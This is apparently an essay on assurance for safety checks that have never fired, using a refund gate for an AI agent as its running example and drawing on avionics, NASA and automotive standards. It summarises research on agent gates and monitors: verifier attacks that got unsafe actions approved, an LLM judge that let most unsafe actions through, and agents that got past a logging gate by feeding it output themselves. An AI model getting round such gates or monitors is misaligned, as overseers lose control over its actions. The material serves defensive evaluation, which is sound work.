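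Most of the missed code handled errors. For example, the software checked for faulty sensor readings, impossible operating modes and implausible battery-bus voltages, but none of these occurred in the first round of tests. Several of the checks weren't in the specification, so nobody testing against it would have thought to trigger them.

Most of the new tests passed, so a developer who had read this code and declared it correct would have been mostly right. But when a test selected an incorrect magnetometer reading, the code for handling that error crashed because it used a pointer that the program had never set. Another test showed that an error in one sun sensor made the software discard the data from all of them. That was reasonable for a brief interruption, but if one sensor had failed permanently, the satellite would have had no sun-sensor data.

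The most instructive fault involved the solar paddles. The software chose between two sets of physical constants by checking whether a variable equalled 1, which had once meant that the paddles were open. The developers later changed the variable to record each of the four paddles separately, so it equalled 15 when all of them were open, but they didn't update every comparison. As a result, the software used the constants for closed paddles when the paddles were open, and the difference was too small for the first tests to detect. The outdated comparison looked correct to anyone who remembered the variable's old meaning, much as `amount > 500` looks correct to someone who doesn't know about split ledger lines.

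The study covered a single project, and the researchers ran these tests on a workstation instead of the satellite's processor. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study still shows that code that handles rare errors can contain serious faults after a full round of ordinary testing.

### When analysis can justify a gap

According to Pothon, DO-178C calls for additional analysis only where developers can't verify a requirement by running the software in a realistic test environment. The refund gate would not qualify, because its developers can send it a large refund whenever they like.

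NASA's wording is broader. The notes to *SWE-189*, the requirement on measuring code coverage in the agency's software engineering rules, allow projects to complete the coverage with further requirements-based tests, inspection or analysis. If coverage is still below 100%, the project has to identify which of the same four causes applies and act on it. Software assurance staff also assess the risk of leaving the code untested and record why that is or isn't acceptable.

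A formal tool can supply part of the analysis. Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues (2015), in *Assisted Coverage Closure*, built one for developers of car software. For each piece of code that the tests missed, it searches for inputs that would make the program execute it. There are three possible results:

- The tool finds suitable inputs, and an engineer works out from the requirements what the program should do with them.
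- It proves that no inputs can reach the code, and the coverage report marks the code as "proven infeasible".
- It can't determine either, and the gap stays open until someone searches further.

A proof that code is unreachable justifies leaving it untested only if nobody needs that code to run. For example, the tool could prove that the original gate's `return BLOCK` is unreachable, because the ledger splits large refunds. If the developers then excluded that line from the coverage calculation, they could report full coverage for a gate that can't refuse anything. Nellis and colleagues list programming errors among the reasons for unreachable code, and those errors need fixing. A developer therefore has to check which requirement the unreachable code serves before accepting the proof as a justification.

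The tool's intended users work under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, which grades safety needs from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Branch coverage, which is close to decision coverage, is "recommended" at level A and "highly recommended" at levels B to D. MC/DC is "highly recommended" only at level D.

Nellis and colleagues treat defensive programming and error handling separately from other unreachable code. Both may be unreachable in normal operation by design, and the researchers state that exercising them requires fault injection, such as disconnecting the ledger during a refund. This advice is their own, as the ISO 26262 table they reproduce covers only the coverage criteria.

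Weiss, Schulz and Wittner (2026), in *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software*, are more permissive. Their goal is that tests have executed every piece of code or the developers have justified the gap, which they call "covered or justified". They list five common kinds of justified gap:

- defensive code that should not run in normal operation
- extreme conditions that are too expensive or impractical to create
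- states that would be unsafe to provoke on the real system
- features that the current configuration doesn't use
- partly used older or third-party code

Defensive code is the most doubtful item on this list. No safety check is supposed to fire in normal operation, so accepting that as a reason not to test would excuse any check that had never fired. The crash in HETE-2's error handler occurred in this kind of code. Developers can often trigger such code in a test even if it should never run in normal use.

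Danger is a better reason for not testing, but it may rule out only a test on the real system. The researchers who broke the cables of a surgical robot could have tried the most damaging faults in a simulation first. Outsiders have more trouble judging whether a test would cost too much, since only the developers know what it would require.

Weiss and colleagues all work for companies that sell testing products, and their paper doesn't measure how often justified gaps turn out to hide faults. Their rules for recording a justification are useful all the same. Each exclusion needs a documented reason and a link to the exact code it covers, and developers have to be able to review it again after the code changes. Together with NASA's rules, this suggests that a justification for an unfired refusal should contain:

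- the refusal and the requirement it serves
- the reason why a test can't trigger it, including in a simulation
- the analysis that replaces the test, with its assumptions
- the harm that could follow if the analysis is wrong, and who accepted that risk
- the changes that would make the justification out of date

"The code looks correct" would supply part of the third item and none of the others.

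Weiss and colleagues also warn that coverage applies to only one build. In some programs, developers include or leave out code with a build setting, so full coverage of one version is no evidence about code missing from it. That code may ship to another customer. The build used to measure coverage can also differ from the shipped one. In one indicative measurement, adding the usual counters to a database program increased its size by 62.5% and its running time by 147%.

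### NASA's stricter rule for hazards

A second NASA requirement, *SWE-192*, seems to conflict with accepting inspection or analysis. Under it, the project manager must "verify through test" the software requirements that trace to a hazardous event, its cause or a technique for mitigating it. A safety check is usually such a technique. The rule has no exception for hazards that are rare or hard to create.

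The two requirements are compatible because one concerns code and the other what the software must achieve. If the shop followed NASA's rules and treated an improper refund as a hazard, it would have to test the requirement to refuse unapproved refunds above 500 dollars, however clear the code was. It would also have to test any requirement to refuse refunds when the ledger fails.

But the gate might have two refusals that both respond to a ledger failure, like A and B in the repaired version. One test of a ledger failure could then verify the requirement even if it reached only one of them, and inspection might be enough for the other. The same argument wouldn't work for the 500-dollar limit, because only one refusal enforces it.

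SWE-192 also doesn't require the test to use a real hazard, so a team could trigger the check more safely, for example by disconnecting a simulated sensor instead of damaging a spacecraft.

A newer rule, NASA's *SWE-219*, allows even less untested code by requiring full MC/DC for every safety-critical software component. If a project falls short, NASA's technical authorities must review the reasons and approve a waiver. NASA acknowledges that projects often can't reach full MC/DC for an operating system they have bought, such as VxWorks. In that case, projects may rely partly on the supplier's certification and testing, but should still test the critical functions thoroughly.

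### Proof tests for rarely used hardware

Protective hardware can go for long periods without being triggered, so the engineers who maintain it also operate it on purpose at regular intervals. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, calls this a *proof test*.

A valve that should close if the pressure in a pipe gets too high could stick open without anyone noticing, because it doesn't have to close in normal operation. Engineers call this a *dangerous undetected failure*. During a proof test, they try to close the valve and repair it if it doesn't move.

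Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and *T* the time between proof tests. Right after a successful test, the valve works. The chance that it has failed after time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* as long as the result is small. It therefore rises in almost a straight line from 0 to λ*T*, and the average over the whole interval is about half the final value:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

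"On demand" means at a moment when the pressure really is too high. Suppose such failures occur at a rate of 2 per million hours. The time between tests makes a large difference:

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | 0.0088 | The valve fails about once in 114 demands |
| 10 years (87,600 hours) | 0.088 | The valve fails about once in 11 demands |

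For ten years, the exact average is 0.083, because the straight line slightly overstates the risk over such a long interval.

The formula assumes that each test finds every dangerous failure. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of them, because it confirms that the valve moves but not that it seals. Without a more thorough test, the other 10% go unnoticed, and the average over ten years is about 0.017, almost twice as high as with a perfect test.

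The formula also assumes the valve was known to work at some earlier time. There is no such time for a safety check that has never fired, so nobody can calculate how likely it is to have failed since.

### What carries over to software

The refund gate's code doesn't wear out, so its chance of failure doesn't rise from zero over time as the valve's does. A refusal with a misspelt `BLOCK` is broken from the first day. Repeating the same test on the same code, with the same data and environment, normally gives the same result.

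IEC 61508 therefore treats software faults as systematic failures, separate from the random hardware failures that the formula describes. Hayhurst and colleagues go further, accepting the usual statistical methods of quality control for hardware but ruling them out for software. Ruling out every use of statistics would be too sweeping, because we can still use a set of test requests to estimate how often a trained model misses fraud, for example. But that estimate concerns variation between requests rather than the deterioration over time that the valve formula describes.

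DO-178C has a related rule for developers who want credit for their software's past service. Pothon explains that they count flight hours for software in continuous use, and demands for software that runs only when needed, such as landing-gear software. They also have to consider whether any of the code was inactive during that time. By this measure, a refund gate that had run for ten years without receiving a large unapproved refund would have ten years of service but no demands on its refusal code.

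The match between the software and its surroundings can deteriorate. Suppose the shop's accountants update the ledger to record refunds as negative numbers. The gate would then compare −900 with 500 and return ALLOW, although nobody had changed its code. Someone could also raise the limit in a settings file, or the provider of a fraud model could replace the model with another version, as happened during Yang's tests.

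Under NASA's guidance on reused software, projects have to compare the software's old and new roles and look for changes in dependencies, interfaces and operating conditions that could expose a weakness. The guidance cites past accidents in which software failed after a project reused it without proper validation.

The valve formula would apply to such changes only if they broke the gate at a steady, known rate, and developers rarely know the rate. Developers can tell when many of these changes happen, such as a new release or a ledger update, and can repeat the 900-dollar test after each one with the real ledger and current settings. Regular drills are still useful for changes that nobody tells them about.

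## How much credit does an unfired check deserve, and how should it be reported?

The refund gate's developers can look up in a safety standard whether they may leave a refusal untested, but they still have to decide how far to trust that refusal and what to write about it in the validation report. Under the strict position, a check gets no credit until somebody has seen it refuse, while under the graded position it gets credit for exactly what analysis of its code has shown.

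### The strict position

Hill takes the strict view that nobody has seen a gate work until they have seen it reject something. The best argument for this is how often careful people misjudge checks, including their own. Hill's measuring tools reported success seven times while measuring nothing, and he had built four of them to detect that fault. Eleven times during his study, Jeon made the mistake he was studying, even though he had already classified it and was using software meant to prevent it. People looking for vacuous passes still produce them, so a developer's opinion that a gate looks correct should not count for much.

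The strict rule also keeps its meaning when summarised. In the four *IACDM* projects where the logging hook failed, the agents got past the gate by feeding it real test output themselves, and all four disclosed this. But the criterion in the record showed only that the tests had passed. A careful statement of what a code reading did and didn't establish could be lost from a summary in the same way.

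The main objection to the strict rule is that it discards useful information. Reading the refund gate's code exposed two defects that a single successful refusal would have missed. Yet the rule gives no credit to a gate whose code someone has read line by line, just as it gives none to a gate whose code nobody has read.

A refusal can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Hill could delete two thirds of his verifier's refusals without any test failing, so seeing one refusal work is little evidence that the others in the same gate do. Some checks also refuse things they should allow. Xu calculates that if one build in ten were broken, even the best of his 13 checks would raise false alarms on 4.3% of all builds and correct alarms on 2.7%. A developer who adopts the strict rule should therefore apply it to each refusal separately and also confirm that the gate allows similar harmless cases.

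### The graded position

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) give an example of graded credit in *Hallucination as Exploit*. They built a gate for AI agents that read screenshots, documents and web pages. These agents can misread a page and act on a false belief, for example that a payment is going to a trusted recipient. The gate ignores what the agent writes about the page and allows an action only if separate programs, called verifiers, have certified every fact the action depends on.

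Someone can establish from the gate's rules alone that it never allows an action with a missing certificate. Zhang and colleagues call this a "design property" and keep it apart from their measurements. They then give an upper limit on the chance that an unsupported claim still leads to approval:

chance of wrongful approval ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the chance that the list of required facts omits one that matters, and δ_impl is the chance that the action gets around the gate. Each ε_p is the chance that the verifiers certify an unsupported fact *p*, and the sum covers all the unsupported facts. A wrongful approval requires at least one of these failures, so its chance can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

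For the refund gate, δ_schema would cover a rule in the refund policy that the code leaves out, δ_impl would cover the batch route, and ε would be the chance that the ledger lookup returns too small an amount. In the original gate, the lookup understated every refund above 400 dollars. For those refunds ε was 1, so the limit was at least 100% and guaranteed nothing, even though the gate correctly compared the amount it received with 500.

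Zhang and colleagues attacked the verifiers 1,500 times, and 15% of the attacks got an unsafe action approved. After four repairs to the verifiers, none of 1,700 attacks did, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 0.22% for attacks of these kinds. The gate required certificates both before and after the repairs, so its design property held even while about 225 unsafe actions were getting through with false certificates.

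The strict reply is that graded credit depends on the developer's list of what could go wrong. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the required facts for 12 new tools, it exactly matched only 46% of the facts experts had defined. A developer who leaves a condition off the list will not notice that it has earned no credit.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "verified". Developers can satisfy both sides by calling a check "verified" only if somebody has seen it stop the action, and otherwise calling it "reviewed" and stating what the review established.

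### What a reading and a test are worth

Some assumed numbers show how much each kind of evidence could add. If 200 of 1,000 gates have a defect that would let an improper refund through, a gate picked at random has a 20% chance of being defective.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 gates are defective, and a careful reader finds 60% of the defective gates and never reports a fault in a sound one. The reader finds 120 defective gates. The other 880 get a clean report, and 80 of those are defective. A clean report lowers the chance that a gate is defective from 20% to about 9%.

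The developer then runs a triggering test that catches 80% of the remaining defects. It finds 64 of the 80, leaving 16 defective gates among 816, or about 2%. In general, if *p* is the initial chance of a defect, *r* the share of defects that the reader catches and *t* the share of the rest that the test catches, the final chance is:

*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *t*) + 1 − *p*]

The result depends heavily on the reader. One who caught only a third of the defects would lower the 20% to 14%.

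The credit also depends on whether the reader and the test miss the same defects. Suppose 133 of the 200 defects are in the gate's code and 67 are outside it, such as the ledger splitting large refunds. A reader who catches 90% of the defects in the code and none of the others catches 60% overall. Of the 80 left, 13 are in the code and 67 are outside it. A test that passes 900 directly to the decision function can't catch any of those 67.

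| After a clean reading, the developer runs | Defective gates left | Sound gates | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| A test that catches 80% of the remaining defects | 16 | 800 | 2.0% |
| A test that catches half of them | 40 | 800 | 4.8% |
| A test that catches only the 13 in the code | 67 | 800 | 7.7% |

A test can catch most defects and still catch only half of those the reader missed. If it catches 160 of the original 200 defects and the reader missed the other 40, the final chance of a defect is 4.8%, the same as if the developer had run the test without reading the code.

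Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, measured the effect of shared mistakes among language models. Four models decided which rules a fixed check could settle and which needed judgement. For regulations, where the models tended to err in opposite directions, 97% of the rules that all four called checkable really were. For the rules of a deployed credit agent, where the models erred in the same direction, the figure was 83% (34 of 41), compared with a base rate of 67% among all the agent's rules.

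The agent had only 73 rules, and the reference labels for the regulations came from another language model, so the percentages are uncertain. The comparison is still a warning for developers who ask one model to read a gate and another to write its test. *Bounded Loops* recommends measuring a gate against defects its author did not write, and the same reasoning supports using an independent reader.

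### When credit by reading is defensible

A developer has a good case for relying on a reading when all of these are true:

- The code is short and deterministic, so a reader can follow every route.
- The reader has traced each input to a source that the agent cannot alter.
- Errors in the check lead to a refusal.
- Somebody has seen the same refusal mechanism stop an action elsewhere.
- The reader has examined the deployed build and its settings.
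- The reader did not write the check.
- Nobody can safely create the hazard, even in a simulation.

Tracing a check's inputs can show that a rule is harder to check than it looks. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A check that reads this field would only show what the agent recorded, because the agent writes the field itself. Rhodes accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write.

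How much harm a small coding mistake can do depends on whether a check allows or blocks the action when it crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates around an airline's customer-service agent. If one of their gates crashes, the software records the error and allows the action, which avoids blocking legitimate requests. A misspelt name in a refusal branch would therefore let the action through, whereas a gate that fails closed would still block it.

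If an unfired check relies on a mechanism that has already worked elsewhere, someone reading its code has less to verify. The repaired refund gate returns the same BLOCK for a large unapproved refund, a ledger failure and an order with no ledger lines. If BLOCK has already stopped payment of a large unapproved refund, the reader only has to confirm that the other two situations also return BLOCK.

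If testing a check would be dangerous, that explains why the developers have no test, but it doesn't make reading the code any more reliable. They should record the missing test as a justified gap.

### When credit by reading is unwarranted

The refund gate fails the last item on the list, because a test account and a 900-dollar order are enough to trigger it. The developers therefore have no good reason to accept a 9% risk that they could reduce to 2% in an afternoon. Jeon reviews nine cases of checks that passed without examining what they were supposed to, and concludes that cost was not the barrier in any of them.

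Reading is also a poor substitute for a test when the decision depends on something outside the code. The refund gate depends on how the ledger stores refunds, which its own code doesn't show. Trained models are an even clearer case. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether an agent's actions were safe. In their published instructions, they warned it that web pages and tool results may contain attacks, and told it that only the user's original instruction counts. A reader would probably approve of these instructions, but the judge allowed 99% of the unsafe actions, and four improved versions still allowed between 79% and 91%. The researchers were comparing these judges with their own system, so another team might have got better results from them, but nobody could have predicted the 99% by reading the instructions.

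A check also needs stronger evidence if it is the only barrier. Suppose there is a 9% chance that the gate has a defect that lets an improper refund through. A second control that stops 90% of such refunds would reduce the chance of one getting through from 9% to about 0.9%.

Finally, when the code or anything it depends on changes, a check loses the credit it got from being read until someone examines the change. If a reader approved the gate before the accountants started recording refunds as negative numbers, that approval doesn't cover how the gate handles those refunds now.

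### Grading the refund gate

Suppose the developers have repaired the gate and sent both payment routes through it. A colleague who didn't write it has read the code, but the only tests are still the 200 small refunds. The six conditions then earn different amounts of credit:

| Condition | What the evidence supports | What is missing | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route calls the gate | The reader followed both routes to `payments.send` through the gate | A search for other programs that can send payments | Strong within this program |
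| The inputs are true | The amount is the sum of the order's ledger lines | A comparison of that sum with a real split refund | Partial |
| The test covers every hazardous state | The comparison matches the policy for a single refund | A decision about several smaller refunds on one order | Partial |
| The refusal branch runs as written | The reader found inputs that reach it and confirmed that it returns BLOCK | A run that takes the branch | Strong, but untested |
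| The system obeys the refusal and stays safe | The caller stops when it receives BLOCK | A real payment that the gate has stopped, and a record of what the agent did next | Partial |
| The running build and settings are the ones examined | Nothing | A comparison with what the shop runs | None |

On the strict position, the whole gate is graded "none". The graded table is more useful to the developers because it shows them what to do next. They shouldn't average it into a single grade, though, because all six conditions have to hold together. Even if each independently had a 95% chance of holding, all six would hold only about 74% of the time.

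Submitting an unapproved $900 refund through each route in the deployed system would supply most of the missing evidence. The developers would still have to look for other programs that can send payments and decide how the policy applies to several smaller refunds.

### How recent papers on AI agents word their claims

Zhang and colleagues label their results by type of evidence. Their gate stopped every unsafe action in 7,488 recorded tasks, but they call this a sanity check because they had supplied the correct certificates themselves. This is like testing the refund gate with a stand-in ledger that always returns the full amount. In a more demanding test, the real verifiers had to produce the certificates. None of 140 unsafe actions got through, which puts the upper limit on the rate of unsafe actions getting through at 2.67%.

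The paper also lists what it does not claim, including robustness against attackers who adapt to the verifiers. In one test, 428 of 600 attacks succeeded by removing or renaming fields in the data that the verifiers read. These attacks require control of the underlying infrastructure, but a reader who sees only the zeros in the abstract would not know about them.

The phrase "by construction" needs particular care. Rhodes describes an early design in which a fixed check could replace a language-model judge only if it agreed with a reference judge on held-out cases. Rhodes attributed no missed violations to this design in a trial on synthetic data, and wrote in an appendix that the safety property "holds by construction rather than empirically". But the construction guaranteed only agreement with the reference judge on the held-out cases, and saying so would have been more accurate. When Rhodes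 applied this kind of gate to the EU AI Act and required full agreement, about 9 of the 43 rules it accepted needed judgement. Rhodes replaced the design and says that no claim in the main text depends on the appendix.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a gate that refuses destructive requests by default but allows them with approval. The paper discloses that the approval route was "never used", so the experiment doesn't show whether a genuine approval would have worked or a forged one would have failed.

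According to the study, the number of forbidden requests that succeed behind the gate is also zero by construction, so the 11 requests that the gate blocked are better evidence. They came from 5 of the 90 runs and 4 of the 15 test projects. Each project had its own list of forbidden requests, so the lists for the other 11 projects blocked nothing in any of the 90 runs.

Reddy and colleagues report firings separately for each gate. They compared every blocked action with a correct solution to the task and counted the block as right if the solution also avoided that action:

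| What the gate checks | Times fired | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer may cancel | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Whether the agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Rules for basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Across all the gates, 80% of the refusals were right, and reporting only that figure would have hidden the baggage gate's failure. The audit covers only cases where a gate fired, so it can't show how many forbidden actions each gate missed.

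Another of Reddy and colleagues' gates never fired on a different set of 200 tasks. They don't count this as a success, because bad requests in those tasks usually cause an error anyway, which left the gate little to catch. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the gate would have fired if needed.

Two searches of recent preprints found no paper that credits an unfired gate on code inspection alone. The searches did not cover system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, so they can't show how common the practice is. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* comes closest, but its gate fired 18 times, and the author's code review supplements those rejections. The paper describes its support for the gate as engineering evidence, not formal proof, and lists the requirements that each altered part failed.

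### A model report entry

Xu argues that an inventory of checks is not evidence about a gate. A useful entry also needs the three-valued record, the number of trigger conditions and the limits of the reading. For the repaired refund gate, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check | Refund gate: refuse any unapproved refund above 500 dollars |
| Status | **Reviewed, not verified. Nobody has seen this refusal fire.** |
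| Validation record | Fired: 0. Ran without firing: 200. Did not run: 0. |
| Trigger conditions | None in 200 scenarios. The largest refund was 180 dollars, and the ledger lookup worked every time. |
| Reader | A developer who did not write the gate; name, date and code version attached |
| Routes examined | `issue_refund` and `issue_batch` |
| What the reading established | Both routes call the gate. An amount above 500 without approval returns BLOCK. Ledger errors and missing ledger lines also return BLOCK. The caller stops on BLOCK. |
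| Assumptions | The ledger lines add up to the full refund. Only the approval service can set `approved`. No other program can send payments. |
| Known gap | Several refunds on one order, each below the limit |
| Deployed build and settings | Nobody has compared them with the code that the reader examined. |
| Reason for having no triggering test | None. A test account and a 900-dollar order are available. |
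| Action before release | Submit an unapproved 900-dollar refund through each route in the deployed build, and confirm that no money leaves. Repeat with a 180-dollar refund and confirm that it goes out. |
| Status if both tests succeed | Verified for a single unapproved 900-dollar refund on each route, in the named build. The reading extends this to other amounts above 500 dollars. |
| Review again after | Any change to the gate, its callers, the ledger format, the approval service, the limit or the Python version |
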